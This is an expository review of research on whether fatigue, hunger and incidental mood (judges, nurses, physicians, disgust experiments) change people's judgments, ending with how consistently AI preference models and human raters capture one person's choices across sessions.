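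Meier and colleagues found that prisoners who appeared later were less likely to have a lawyer but were otherwise similar, and they report little sign that time management was the main cause of the drop in parole grants. However, two of the four researchers had worked on the original study, and the judges also postponed more cases late in a session, as one would expect if they were running out of time. The judges probably did become somewhat less likely to grant parole as a session went on, but neither dataset shows whether the cause was tiredness, hunger or something else. Parole records also can't show how often a judge would have ruled differently on the same prisoner at another point in the session, because each prisoner appeared at only one point.

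### Judges who fast

In *Ramadan Fasting Increases Judicial Leniency in Judges from Pakistan and India*, Mehmood, Seror and Chen (2023) analysed about half a million criminal cases decided by some 10,000 judges over half a century. They found that judges were more lenient during Ramadan, when observant Muslims neither eat nor drink between dawn and sunset. This is the opposite of what we would expect if hunger made judges harsher.

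The length of the fast varies because the Islamic calendar moves through the seasons and day length depends on latitude. On the same date, a judge in the far north of India may fast up to two hours longer or shorter than one in the far south. Muslim judges were more likely to acquit for each extra hour of fasting, by 4 percentage points in Pakistan and 7 in India. Longer days had no such effect in other months, or on non-Muslim judges during Ramadan. Courts in both countries assign cases to judges at random, so Muslim and non-Muslim judges should have had similar cases.

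These comparisons make it unlikely that the season or the length of the day explains the result, but they can't separate hunger from the ritual, because a longer fast makes a judge hungrier and is also a more demanding religious practice. Ramadan also involves prayer, reflection and self-restraint, and it changes when people sleep and eat. Fasting judges have chosen to go without food for a reason they value, unlike a parole judge whose lunch is late. So the study doesn't show that hunger makes people merciful. If hunger does make judges harsher, something else about Ramadan outweighed that effect.

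Two other details fit a religious explanation better than a physical one. In India, Muslim judges seemed to stay more lenient for several months after Ramadan, when they were no longer fasting, although this estimate was imprecise. The judges also knew about the change, unlike the parole boards. *Judges fasting for Ramadan are more lenient* (2023), a news report on the study, says that the judges Mehmood spoke to in Pakistan all agreed they were "too lenient" during the month.

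It is hard to say whether the rulings were too lenient. For each extra hour of fasting, higher courts were about 5 per cent less likely to overturn an appealed ruling, and defendants were no more likely to face a new criminal case later. Mehmood and colleagues take this as a sign that the rulings did not get worse. But if higher courts overturn acquittals less readily than convictions, more acquittals would by themselves make reversals rarer.

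The statistical evidence is also weaker than half a million cases might suggest. Wu (2026) reproduced the main result in *A Computational and Robustness Reproduction of "Ramadan Fasting Increases Leniency in Judges"* and found that it held up under most alternative analyses. But it was no longer statistically significant when Wu allowed for the possibility that rulings in the same month share other influences, such as a policy change or a shocking crime in the news. The clock-change study, which covered 12 Mondays, had a similar weakness.

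### Nurses at the end of a shift

Most of the wider research on decision fatigue comes from healthcare. *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 publications, including 72 quantitative studies. Of the quantitative tests, 45 per cent found a significant effect. Only about 5 per cent should have found one if decision fatigue didn't exist and researchers published every test they planned.

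Fatigue may not be the cause of these patterns. Studies with striking results are easier to publish, and different patients come at different times of day. Maier and colleagues also found that researchers define decision fatigue inconsistently, which gives them many ways to find it. For example, Andersson and colleagues note that researchers have blamed decision fatigue both for more antibiotic prescriptions and for fewer recommendations for surgery.

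To avoid these problems, Andersson and colleagues studied nurses on Sweden's national medical advice line. The nurses take one call after another and rate how urgently each caller needs to see someone in person, on a five-point scale from "wait" to "immediately". The researchers developed their tests on an earlier set of calls, and a journal accepted their plan before they obtained the new data.

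In the new data, nurses gave the highest rating to 14.8 per cent of calls at around 8 a.m., 19.3 per cent at 6 p.m. and 21.1 per cent at midnight. Changes in the callers may explain this rise, which looks like an effect of fatigue. Local clinics close in the evening, and someone who phones about a stomach ache at midnight is probably in more pain than someone who phones about one after breakfast.

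For a fairer comparison, Andersson and colleagues compared nurses between 1 and 5 p.m., when the morning and afternoon shifts overlap. Nurses on the morning shift had worked 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked little more than half an hour and taken about four. Callers could reach a nurse from either shift, and which nurse they got was close to random. The researchers also compared calls just before and just after breaks of 8 to 40 minutes, using only busy periods with at least five calls on each side of the break.

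The researchers predicted that tired nurses would give higher ratings as a precaution, and would more often give their usual rating for that kind of complaint. The main tests used far fewer calls than the study's often-cited total of 231,076.

| Comparison | Outcome | Calls | Effect of fatigue | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of shift against start of shift | Urgency | 9,648 | d = 0.05 | −0.002 to 0.10 |
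| End of shift against start of shift | Usual rating | 6,158 | odds × 1.07 | 0.94 to 1.20 |
| Before a break against after it | Urgency | 3,794 | d = −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Before a break against after it | Usual rating | 2,779 | odds × 0.91 | 0.77 to 1.06 |

None of the tests supported the predictions. Before breaks, when the nurses should have been more tired, both results went slightly in the opposite direction. The largest effect in the predicted direction was on urgency at the end of a shift, and it was small, equivalent to tired nurses rating one call in 14 a single step higher.

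Andersson and colleagues report that the data were at least 22 times as probable if fatigue had no effect as if it had one. Those Bayes factors overstate the case because the alternative hypothesis allows for changes of ten points on a scale only four points wide, and almost any realistic result will favour no effect over such an alternative. A more sensible alternative is a change toward urgency that is probably smaller than 0.2 standard deviations. Against that, the urgency ratings from before and after breaks still favour no effect by about 14 to 1, but those from the shift overlap favour a small change by about 1.4 to 1, which is hardly evidence either way.

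The study therefore cannot rule out a very small effect of a long shift, but it does rule out the large ones in earlier research. In one Swedish orthopaedic clinic, the share of patients scheduled for an operation fell from about 40 to 20 per cent over half a day. Andersson and colleagues designed their tests to detect an effect half that size, or a d of 0.2, and the top of their interval for urgency at the end of a shift is only about 0.1. They did not measure how tired the nurses felt, and software guided the nurses' questions, which may have kept their ratings steady.

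### Busy rather than tired

Doctors seem to decide differently when they have many complicated patients at once. Handel, Heizlsperger and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking versus Doing*, studied two years of records from an emergency department in San Francisco. They found that the same physician was 28 per cent more likely to admit the same kind of patient to hospital when their mental load was in its highest tenth than when it was in its lowest. A physician who admitted 20 out of 100 such patients at the lowest load would admit about 26 at the highest.

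Load here means the demands of a physician's current patients. It falls as soon as patients leave, whereas fatigue lasts until the physician rests. A physician who has just started work and already has eight complicated patients has a high load but little fatigue. Near the end of a long shift, with only one patient left, the same physician has a low load but may be exhausted.

To measure load, Handel and colleagues used what the hospital knew on arrival, such as the main complaint and vital signs, to predict how much work each patient would need. They added up the predictions for all the other patients a physician had been treating in the previous 90 minutes. Their analysis adjusts for load earlier in the shift, time of day and how long the physician had been working, so it compares busy and quiet moments at similar points in a shift. Patients arrive unpredictably, and the department assigns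 them to physicians more or less at random.

Physicians appeared to think less and order more tests when they were busy. When load rose by one standard deviation, they ordered 4 per cent more diagnostic tests in their first batch. They ordered more of the 25 most common tests but fewer of the rarer ones, which target particular diagnoses. Load did not change how much medication they ordered, which is a more routine task. As the cost-of-effort explanation predicts, the physicians relied more on their usual choices when thinking took more effort. That explanation doesn't require any resource to have run out.

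Busy physicians seem to have admitted more patients out of caution. The additional patients were healthier than those the physicians usually admitted, and patients were no more likely to return to hospital within 30 days.

The 28 per cent figure is less secure than the results for tests. It uses the physician's highest load during the patient's visit. A longer visit leaves more time for a busy spell, and admitted patients may stay longer while they wait for a bed. Unless the analysis fully accounts for this, some of the apparent effect of load on admission could arise because admission raises the measured load. The results for tests don't have this problem, because they use the load just before the physician placed the order.

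The two studies don't conflict. Hours of earlier calls had little effect on the Swedish nurses' ratings, but the nurses took one call at a time. The physicians acted differently when other patients needed attention at the same moment. Most people who answer questions about their values take them one at a time, like the nurses, and the volunteers who made 900 choices between gambles became more consistent as they went along. But someone who answers sixty questions about kidney patients on a phone while cooking dinner and watching children is more like the physicians.

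## Does mood change moral judgment and stated preferences?

Moods induced in the laboratory seem to change moral judgments very little on average, and later teams could not reproduce the large effects found in several well-known experiments. Strong moods in everyday life may matter more, but researchers can't assign them at random, so their effects are harder to measure.

An incidental mood is one whose cause is unrelated to the question at hand. If Ruth is gloomy on Thursday because her football team lost, her gloom is incidental to the choice between the two kidney patients. If she is sad because a friend has just died waiting for a kidney, her sadness isn't incidental, and it may draw her attention to a reason for choosing the patient who has waited longer.

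### How a mood could change an answer

People may treat their mood as information about the question. When asked how wrong an act is, they consult their feelings, and they may mistake a bad feeling with some other cause for a reaction to the act. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scents of right and wrong* that this is most likely when people haven't noticed where the feeling came from. Someone who realises that the room smells should be able to discount the smell.

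Mood may also change how carefully people think. A cheerful person may see no need to look hard at a problem that a worried person would check in detail. A good mood would then make Ruth's choices noisier or push her toward her usual answer, much as a heavy mental load seems to do to doctors. It would not favour either patient.

Alternatively, particular emotions may affect particular judgments. Disgust keeps people away from spoiled food and infection, and some psychologists think it also makes acts seem wrong, especially "purity" violations such as incest or eating a pet. If so, disgust should have effects that sadness or pain doesn't, whereas if mood is only information, any unpleasant feeling might make people judge more harshly.

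### Life satisfaction on a sunny day

The best-known evidence that people use mood as information comes from a telephone survey that Schwarz and Clore published in 1983. Interviewers called fewer than 100 people on sunny or rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People reported being more satisfied on sunny days, but the difference disappeared when the interviewer asked about the weather first, as if people on rainy days had realised why they felt low and corrected for it.

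Much larger surveys have not shown the same pattern. In 2013, Lucas and Lawless analysed answers that more than a million Americans had given over five years, and found no reliable link between the day's weather and life satisfaction. This is strong evidence against a general weather effect, but weaker evidence against the idea that mood affects reported life satisfaction, because ordinary weather may barely change how most people feel. In 2017, Yap and colleagues tested that idea more directly in nine studies, and generally found much smaller effects of mood than the early experiments had suggested.

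### Disgust under hypnosis

The first experiment to link incidental disgust to moral judgment used hypnosis. In *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, Wheatley and Haidt (2005) selected people who were easy to hypnotise and told them to feel a brief pang of disgust whenever they read a certain word, but to forget the instruction. The word was "take" for half of them and "often" for the other half.

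The participants then read six short stories, most of them about clear wrongdoing, such as a congressman who takes bribes while campaigning against corruption. They rated each act from 0 ("not at all morally wrong") to 100 ("extremely morally wrong"). For each participant, three of the six stories contained their own trigger word.

Wheatley and Haidt analysed the 45 of 64 participants who remembered nothing of the instruction. These participants' ratings averaged 73.9 for stories with the trigger word and 64.7 for stories without it. The hypnosis seems to have worked, because when assistants later invited everyone to "take" a cookie, people whose trigger word was "take" took about half as many as the others.

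A second experiment, which analysed 63 of 94 people, found a smaller difference, 73.4 against 69.6, which was significant by one statistical test but not by another. It also included a story in which nobody does anything wrong. Dan, a student council representative, picks discussion topics that will appeal to both professors and students. People rated his behaviour 2.7 without the trigger word and 14.0 with it. One participant explained that "it just seems like he's up to something."

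Later writers have often described this as people condemning Dan out of disgust. May (2014), in *Does Disgust Influence Moral Judgment?*, objects that a rating of 14 out of 100 is still close to "not at all morally wrong". Using an earlier manuscript of the study, May calculates that only about a fifth of the disgusted participants rated Dan above 15, and only two above 65. In the first experiment, only the stories about bribery and about sex between cousins showed a significant difference when each story was analysed separately.

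Nobody rated the same story both with and without the trigger word, so the experiment can't show how many people would have changed their verdict on a particular act.

### Bad smells and dirty desks

In *Disgust as embodied moral judgment*, Schnall, Haidt and colleagues (2008) induced disgust differently in each of four experiments: with a foul smell, a filthy desk, the memory of a disgusting experience, and a film scene in which a man searches a revolting toilet. Disgusted people made harsher moral judgments in all four, but in the last three the effect appeared only among those who pay close attention to their bodily sensations. Sadness did not have the same effect.

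The effect in the smell experiment looks modest. On a seven-point scale where lower numbers meant stronger condemnation, ratings averaged 3.75 in clean air, 3.15 with a mild smell and 3.18 with a strong one. May points out that all three averages fall on the condemning side of the midpoint, and argues that the experiments show at most that people changed how severely they judged an act, not whether they judged it "acceptable" or "wrong".

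May is right that the studies don't demonstrate such a change, but averages can't rule it out. If individual ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5, 57 per cent of them fall on the condemning side of the midpoint when the average is 3.75, and 71 per cent do when it is 3.15. A smell with that effect would change the verdict in about one case in seven, which is as high as the reversal rate for the sacrificial dilemmas after a week. It therefore matters a great deal whether the effect is really that large.

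### Fifty experiments together

In *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, Landy and Goodwin (2015) combined published and unpublished experiments that made people feel disgusted and then measured their moral judgments. Across the 50 that tested whether disgust made those judgments harsher, the average effect was much smaller, at d = 0.11.

| Studies included | Number | Average effect (d) | 95% interval |
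|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 0.11 | 0.04 to 0.19 |
| Published | 31 | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.27 |
| Unpublished | 19 | 0.03 | −0.09 to 0.16 |
| Published, corrected for missing studies | 31 plus 10 estimated | −0.01 | −0.12 to 0.10 |

Small studies give less precise results, which should scatter evenly around the true effect, but too many of the small published studies had large positive effects. Landy and Goodwin corrected for this with a method called trim and fill. They estimated that ten studies with weak or opposite results were missing, and adding them reduced the average effect to zero.

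This method can overcorrect, because small studies may find larger effects for other reasons, such as using stronger smells or supervising participants more closely. The unpublished studies support the same suspicion without relying on that assumption, since their average effect was close to zero. But their interval includes 0.11, so they can't establish that there is no effect.

Even if an effect of 0.11 is real, it would change few verdicts. If half of people condemn an act when in a neutral mood, about 54 per cent would condemn it when disgusted. A two-group experiment would need about 2,600 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. The studies that Landy and Goodwin found had only 5,102 participants in total.

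Landy and Goodwin also suspect that the inductions caused other reactions besides disgust. People who watch a drug addict dig through a filthy toilet may disapprove of the addict as well as feel sick. People who fill in a questionnaire at a sticky desk may be annoyed with the experimenter. Either reaction could carry over to the stories, so they treat 0.11 as an upper limit on the effect of disgust. This limit applies only to the inductions in these studies, not to every disgusting experience.

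### Bitter drinks and clean hands

Smells and tastes were the one promising exception in the meta-analysis, with larger effects than pictures or memories. Schnall, Haidt and colleagues replied in *Landy and Goodwin (2015) Confirmed Most of Our Findings*, where they proposed that taste is an especially powerful way to produce disgust. Landy and Goodwin answered in *Our Conclusions Were Tentative, But Appropriate*.

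Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz found the largest effect of taste on moral judgment in a 2011 experiment. They gave 57 people a bitter herbal drink, fruit punch or water before asking them to judge Wheatley and Haidt's stories. Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,137 people in 11 studies at universities in the United States and Europe (*Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*).

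The next table compares the original effects with the replications. It also includes two experiments on the opposite idea, that feeling clean makes people more lenient. Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan (2014) repeated both with larger samples in *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?* A positive d means harsher judgments. The replication figures for the drinks were calculated from the published test statistics.

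| Comparison | People, original | Effect, original (d) | People, replication | Effect, replication (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitter drink against water | 54 | 1.09 | 1,137 | 0.10 |
| Bitter drink against fruit punch | 54 | 1.22 | 1,137 | −0.05 |
| Thinking about cleanliness | 40 | −0.60 | 208 | −0.01 |
| Washing hands after a disgusting film | 43 | −0.85 | 126 | 0.01 |

(The numbers of people in the first two rows cover all three drinks, and three of the original 57 are missing because they had guessed the hypothesis.)

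People who drank the bitter drink rated it 5.8 out of 7 for disgust, compared with 2.0 for punch and 1.4 for water. Yet their moral ratings averaged 70.7 out of 100, almost the same as the punch group's 71.3. The water group averaged 68.9. One analysis found a significant difference between the bitter drink and water, but disgust can't easily explain it, since the punch had much the same effect. Perhaps any strongly flavoured drink makes a slight difference, or perhaps the water group was lenient by chance.

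The evidence for the defenders' other suggestions is not much stronger. Schnall and colleagues argued that disgust affects moral judgment most in people who don't suspect a link between the two. Among participants who had no idea what Ghelfi and colleagues were testing, the bitter drink raised ratings by 4.5 points compared with water, but the punch raised them by 4.3. This comparison is also unreliable, because people with a bitter taste in their mouth were more likely to guess the study's purpose, so the groups may no longer be alike once those who guessed are left out.

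Johnson, Wortman and colleagues (*The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments*, 2016) found that disgust did not make moral judgments harsher in two samples totalling 1,412 people. They also tested whether disgust mainly affects people who are attentive to their bodies, which could hide its effect in an average, but attention to the body made no difference.

In the cleanliness replications, so many people chose the most extreme rating that a difference between the groups might have been hard to detect. The replications also can't rule out very small effects, but they had at least a 99 per cent chance of detecting effects as large as the original ones.

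Disgust also doesn't seem to make innocent acts look wrong, although the story about Dan suggested that it does. Landy and Goodwin found an average effect of 0.21 on judgments of such acts, but from only 13 studies. *Incidental disgust does not cause moral condemnation of neutral actions* then reported two experiments, with 87 and 510 people, whose data favoured no effect.

### Is it disgust or discomfort?

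Some experiments suggest that any unpleasant feeling might cause the harsher moral judgments that researchers had attributed to disgust. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016) asked people to judge offences with one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or water at room temperature. The people with a hand in ice water gave the harshest judgments. In a second experiment, people with a hand in the vomit recommended harsher punishment for purity violations than for other offences, while those with a hand in ice water recommended harsher punishment for the other offences. That would fit a special link between disgust and purity, but Landy and Goodwin found no such pattern across the earlier studies.

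Li and colleagues used one of the better designs for studying changes within a person. They had 36 students in Guangzhou judge the same six acts in three sessions, two weeks apart and at the same time of day. In random order, the students sat near an open bottle that smelled of fish, one that smelled of strawberries, and one that contained only water.

The students judged acts of harm, such as stepping on a kitten's tail, more harshly with the fishy smell than with the strawberry one. The smell did not affect their judgments of impure acts, such as drinking urine. A special link between disgust and purity would predict the opposite. The fishy smell may have made the students harsher, or the strawberry smell may have made them more lenient.

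The study had only 36 participants. Li and colleagues had also set out three theories beforehand, which predicted a stronger effect on purity, a stronger effect on harm, and a similar effect on both, so almost any harsher judgments in response to the bad smell would have supported one of them. In a second study, with 93 children aged three to six, the smell affected only the four- to five-year-olds, a narrow result that needs replication before anyone relies on it.

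### Comedy before the footbridge

Good moods may affect moral choices too. Cellini and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by Valdesolo and DeSteno in which people watched either five minutes of comedy or part of a documentary, then judged two sacrificial dilemmas. More of the comedy viewers were willing to push a man off a footbridge to save five others.

According to one influential theory, people reject the push because the thought of it upsets them, and accept it when careful reasoning about the number of lives outweighs that upset. A funny clip could make the thought less upsetting. But if the clip had mainly made people think less carefully, the theory would predict that fewer of them would choose to push. If the theory is right, the result is therefore better explained by a change in feelings than by a change in how carefully people thought.

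Few people approve of the push in any mood, so results like this are fragile. Suppose 10 per cent of people would normally approve, and two groups of 40 each watch a film. About four people in each group should approve. If four more in the comedy group happen to approve, that group's approval rate doubles, although the other 90 per cent gave the same answer they would have given anyway. The dilemma volunteers who answered twice, a week apart, reversed their judgment of the footbridge case 10 per cent of the time without any film, so one person's answer is a poor guide to the film's effect on that person.

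A within-person design would be a better test. People would watch both films on different days and judge a new set of similar dilemmas each time, while some would instead watch the same kind of film twice.

### Willingness to pay, risk and patience

Induced moods don't seem to have much effect on the value people place on the environment. In 2017, Hanley and colleagues changed people's emotions in a laboratory before a discrete choice experiment about environmental improvements. The emotions changed as intended, but they found no significant effect on willingness to pay.

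That is reassuring for economists who use such surveys, but people's individual choices could still become more erratic while estimated willingness to pay stays steady, as in the example of the forest plans. To find out, researchers would have to compare the noise in the choices of happy and sad people, or ask each person the same questions twice.

Studies of natural emotions point to larger effects. In 2022, Meier used a long-running German survey that asks the same people every year how often they have recently felt happy, angry, afraid or sad. When a person's happiness, anger or fear changed between years, their willingness to take risks tended to change too. An earlier version of the study also found a link with patience. Because the study compared each person with themselves in other years, lasting differences between cheerful and anxious people can't explain the result.

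Other changes in people's lives might explain part of the link between emotions and attitudes to risk. Someone who loses a job may become more afraid and also have less money to risk. Meier's checks suggested that such explanations played only a limited role, and people's attitudes to risk also changed around the death of a parent or child. But a death in the family can change a person's income, responsibilities and beliefs about the future as well as their emotions, so a more cautious answer afterwards may be a sensible response to new circumstances.

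This survey also measures emotions over several weeks, in interviews a year apart, so a link between an anxious month and caution doesn't show that a person's choices change with their mood within a day. The survey does suggest that the stable averages in laboratory studies may miss changes that follow major events.

### Football losses and juvenile sentences

Sports results let researchers study moods they didn't create. In a 2018 study, Eren and Mocan examined juvenile court decisions in Louisiana from 1996 to 2012. They found that judges gave longer sentences in the week after Louisiana State University's football team unexpectedly lost. Unexpected wins had no effect, and neither did losses in games that experts expected to be close.

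The comparison is useful because a surprise defeat has no bearing on what a defendant did. The pattern was concentrated among judges who had studied at the university and presumably cared most about its team. If the defeats had affected sentences through heavier traffic or a busier police force, other judges' sentences should have changed too. The longer sentences fell mainly on Black defendants, which is more troubling than a uniform rise in severity would be.

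However, a good team rarely loses a game it is expected to win, so the evidence comes from a small number of weeks, however many cases the courts heard in them. The study of sentences after the clock change had the same weakness. Separating judges by the university they attended gives some protection against a chance result, since the coincidence would have to affect alumni in particular, but it also leaves fewer cases in each group.

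Eren and Mocan could not observe the judges' moods. A disappointed judge might have been angry, or might have slept badly after a late game. They also could not see how a judge would have sentenced the same child in another week, and the parole records have the same limitation.

### What would repeated phone surveys show?

Short films and unpleasant smells are poor substitutes for grief, panic or rage, which ethics committees would rightly stop researchers from inducing. A small laboratory effect is therefore weak evidence about how someone would answer a questionnaire on the day their marriage ends. The effect might grow steadily with the strength of the mood, or appear only once the mood is strong enough to crowd out other thoughts.

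The explanation that the feeling was too weak works better for sadness than for disgust. The bitter drink was very disgusting and still made little difference. In an early test by Schnall and colleagues, putting an arm in a slimy substance didn't make people's moral judgments harsher either. The researchers suggested that the source of the disgust was so obvious that people discounted the feeling. They may be right, but if a failed result can always be explained by disgust that was too weak or too obvious, almost no result could count against the theory. Its supporters would need to say in advance how strong and how obvious the feeling should be.

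Repeated phone surveys could measure natural moods more directly. At random moments several times a day, an app would ask people how they feel, what caused the feeling and how they would decide a few moral or practical questions. Researchers could then compare each person's answers when they are unusually sad with their answers when they aren't.

Such a survey could also reveal opposite reactions to sadness in different people, which an average would hide. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 between mood and judgment in one person takes about 85 answers, or four a day for three weeks. A correlation of that size would mean that mood accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation in that person's answers.

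People who saw the same question 85 times would remember their earlier answers, so it would be better to show them new pairs of patients each time and use a preference model to estimate whether they were giving more weight to waiting time than usual. The researchers should also repeat a few questions when a person's mood is about the same, to measure how much answers vary without a change in mood.

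The hardest problem would be telling whether mood caused the change. A visit to a sick relative could make Ruth sad and also teach her something about waiting for treatment. Asking people why they feel as they do would help, although they don't always know. Researchers could also time some of the surveys around events that change people's moods without teaching them anything relevant to the question. If Ruth and other fans of her team judged kidney patients differently after surprise defeats, but people who don't follow football did not, new knowledge about kidneys would be unlikely to explain the difference.

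## How far would an AI's choices diverge between two snapshots of the same person?

In studies of kidney allocation, two models fitted to the same person's answers on different days chose different patients in roughly 15 to 20 per cent of cases. Some of this disagreement arises because there are too few answers to fit a model well, and some because the person answers inconsistently. The average effects of time of day and mood found in the larger studies are too small to explain much of it.

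### Two models of one person

A preference model smooths over some stray answers and also decides cases the person never saw, so counting reversals on repeated questions doesn't show what an AI would do. Boerstler and colleagues therefore fitted a separate model to each session of 60 kidney choices and had pairs of models decide every possible comparison between two patients, 6,561 in their first study and 5.76 million in the second. They used logistic regression (which adds up weighted features, as in Ruth's example) and random forests (which combine the votes of many decision trees).

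Two models can disagree even if the person is perfectly consistent, because 60 answers leave some room for error. To measure this, the researchers replaced each participant's answers with the output of a fixed rule and fitted new models. In the second study, the rule gave the kidney to whoever had waited longer, with ties going to whoever had more elderly dependants, and so on through the other features.

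The table shows how often two models disagreed on average. The ranges cover the two kinds of model.

| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 15–19% | 17–20% |
| Fixed rule, different sessions | 10–12% | 11% |
| Different people, all sessions combined | 20–25% | 22–27% |

Models of the fixed rule disagreed about 60 per cent as often as models of a real person, so more than half of the divergence between Ruth's Monday and Thursday models could come from a shortage of data. The other 5 to 9 percentage points presumably come from inconsistency, but they don't show that anyone's values changed, because random answers to close questions also pull the fitted weights in different directions.

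Two models of the same person disagreed almost as often as models of two different people. The two rates look closer than they are, because the models of different people used up to ten sessions of answers each and so contained less error. Still, some people did vary a lot. For the least consistent participant in the second study, models from different sessions disagreed on about a third of all comparisons.

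### Four hundred people over several sessions

Keswani and colleagues ran a much larger version of this experiment. They recruited 1,410 people through the survey company Qualtrics for five sessions, an average of 45 hours apart. The patients now differed on up to eight features, including the chance that the body would reject the kidney. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and six of the pairs appeared twice in every session.

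The repeated pairs varied in difficulty according to how many features favoured each patient. In the two easiest pairs, one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other. In two other pairs, two features favoured each patient and the rest were the same. In the last two, four features favoured each patient. People departed from their usual choice 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, and more often on the pairs with more trade-offs.

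Two answers from the same person can disagree more often than this, as in the earlier kidney experiments. For the hardest pair, the rate of disagreement should be between 20 and 32 per cent, depending on whether some people waver a lot or everyone wavers a little.

These results leave out most of the recruits. Of the 1,227 who passed the attention checks, only 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, the minimum for the analysis, and 132 completed all five. People who answer carelessly probably also tend to drop out, so the missing recruits may have been less consistent than those who stayed.

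Keswani and colleagues mention time of day and attention as possible causes of the instability, but they did not test the effect of either time of day or mood. Their records apparently include the time of each entry, so someone who knew the participants' time zones might still be able to test whether time of day matters.

To compare models from different sessions, the researchers had each pair of models decide 10,000 random comparisons and corrected the result for agreement by chance:

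model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 80 per cent of the comparisons and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, the stability is 0.6. Models from sessions further apart in time agreed slightly less, with a correlation of −0.12. Real changes of view, unlike pure noise, would produce such a decline, but the decline was small over about eight days.

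### Four groups of participants

Keswani and colleagues then split the participants at the median, both by how stable their repeated answers were and by how stable their models were.

| Repeated answers | Session models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but used more features at the start |
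| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features, and the weights kept moving |

The researchers split the group at the median, so half of the participants count as unstable on each measure, however consistent people are in general. The published formula for model stability also sums the agreement between consecutive sessions. Attending three sessions gives two comparisons and attending five gives four, so people who left early would look less stable unless the researchers adjusted for this.

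The evidence that the least stable group kept changing their weights is weaker than it looks. The researchers report a correlation of 0.74 between session number and the total movement in these people's weights. But the total is cumulative, so it can't fall, and noisy answers would move the fitted weights in every session even if people's values stayed the same.

People in the first two groups simplified their choices over time, perhaps because they got tired and took a shortcut, or because they worked out what mattered most to them. Participants who finished all five sessions scored how much each feature had influenced them, and those with stable answers credited more features than their choices reflected. That fits a shortcut somewhat better than a considered decision to simplify. But the differences between the groups were borderline, and they disappeared when people ranked the features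 or described their strategy in words.

### Errors that grow after training

The researchers also tested how well AI models could predict each person's choices. For each person, they trained a small neural network on 80 per cent of the answers and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on half of everyone's combined answers. Its gap between those two groups was only 5 points, but it made more errors than the personal networks in all four groups.

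Some of these errors occur even when the model has learned what the person values. If Ruth chooses Patient A eight times out of ten, a model that correctly learns she prefers A and always predicts it will still be wrong about two of her ten answers. The size of the gap also depends partly on how the researchers formed the groups. They sorted people by how much their answers and models varied, and people whose answers vary are harder to predict.

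The last test most closely resembles a developer questioning people once and then deploying a system. Keswani and colleagues trained a model on a single session and tracked its errors across all later sessions. For the least stable group, errors increased significantly with the number of questions since training for models trained on the first, third or fourth session. For the second session, the increase fell just short of significance.

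The increase was small compared with the initial error rate. In the published regressions, the error rate for this group began at roughly 20 to 27 per cent and rose by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the training session. Retraining the model every few days could therefore remove only a small part of its errors. Real changes of view might add up to much more over months or years, and the researchers list the short study period as a limitation.

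### Simulating a thousand people

Researchers who build AI simulations of individuals face the same problem with a wider range of questions. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered a long social survey and a personality questionnaire, and played five economic games for real money. The researchers gave an AI model one participant's information at a time and had it predict that person's answers to survey questions it hadn't seen. Two weeks later, they asked the participants the same questions again.

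| Prediction based on | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts, such as age and politics | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a model trained on other people's answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

About one in five survey answers changed in two weeks, similar to the kidney results, although many of these questions had more than two possible answers. The best simulation came within about four points of the person's own consistency. That gap is larger than it sounds, because guessing the most common answer already gets 59 per cent right. The person's own consistency was 20 points above that guess, and the best simulation gained about 16 of those points.

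Park and colleagues use people's own consistency as a benchmark, but a model could exceed it. Suppose someone gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 88 per cent of the time. Two of their answers agree about 79 per cent of the time, but a model that always predicts the usual answer is right 88 per cent of the time. Because any single answer may not be the person's usual one, a model that combines many answers could predict them better than one earlier answer does.

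Adding interview and survey answers to demographic facts didn't make the simulations more accurate in the economic games. On the researchers' scale, people's second choices differed from their first by 0.21 on average. Simulations based on demographic facts alone were off by 0.27, and those with the added answers were off by 0.29. What people say about themselves seems to predict their other statements better than it predicts what they do with money.

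### Do people who rate AI agree with themselves?

Companies train chatbots partly on human ratings of their replies, and few datasets include the same reply twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which people compared two AI replies to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same reply 68 per cent of the time.

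The remaining 32 per cent aren't all reversals, because people could also say the two replies were about the same. But the disagreement is large for a choice people had made only three days before, about their own questions. The researchers then tested their preference model only on replies that someone had called "much better". It predicted 73 per cent of those choices, and people had repeated such choices 74 per cent of the time.

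*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* lists 44 cases from the PRISM dataset in which someone scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The average gap was 35 points. One person gave 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to the same exchange, in which the user says hello and the AI offers to help. The researchers picked these cases for their large gaps, so the cases don't show how often people contradict themselves. Among 683 pairs of identical or very similar exchanges, about 20 per cent had gaps of at least 15 points.

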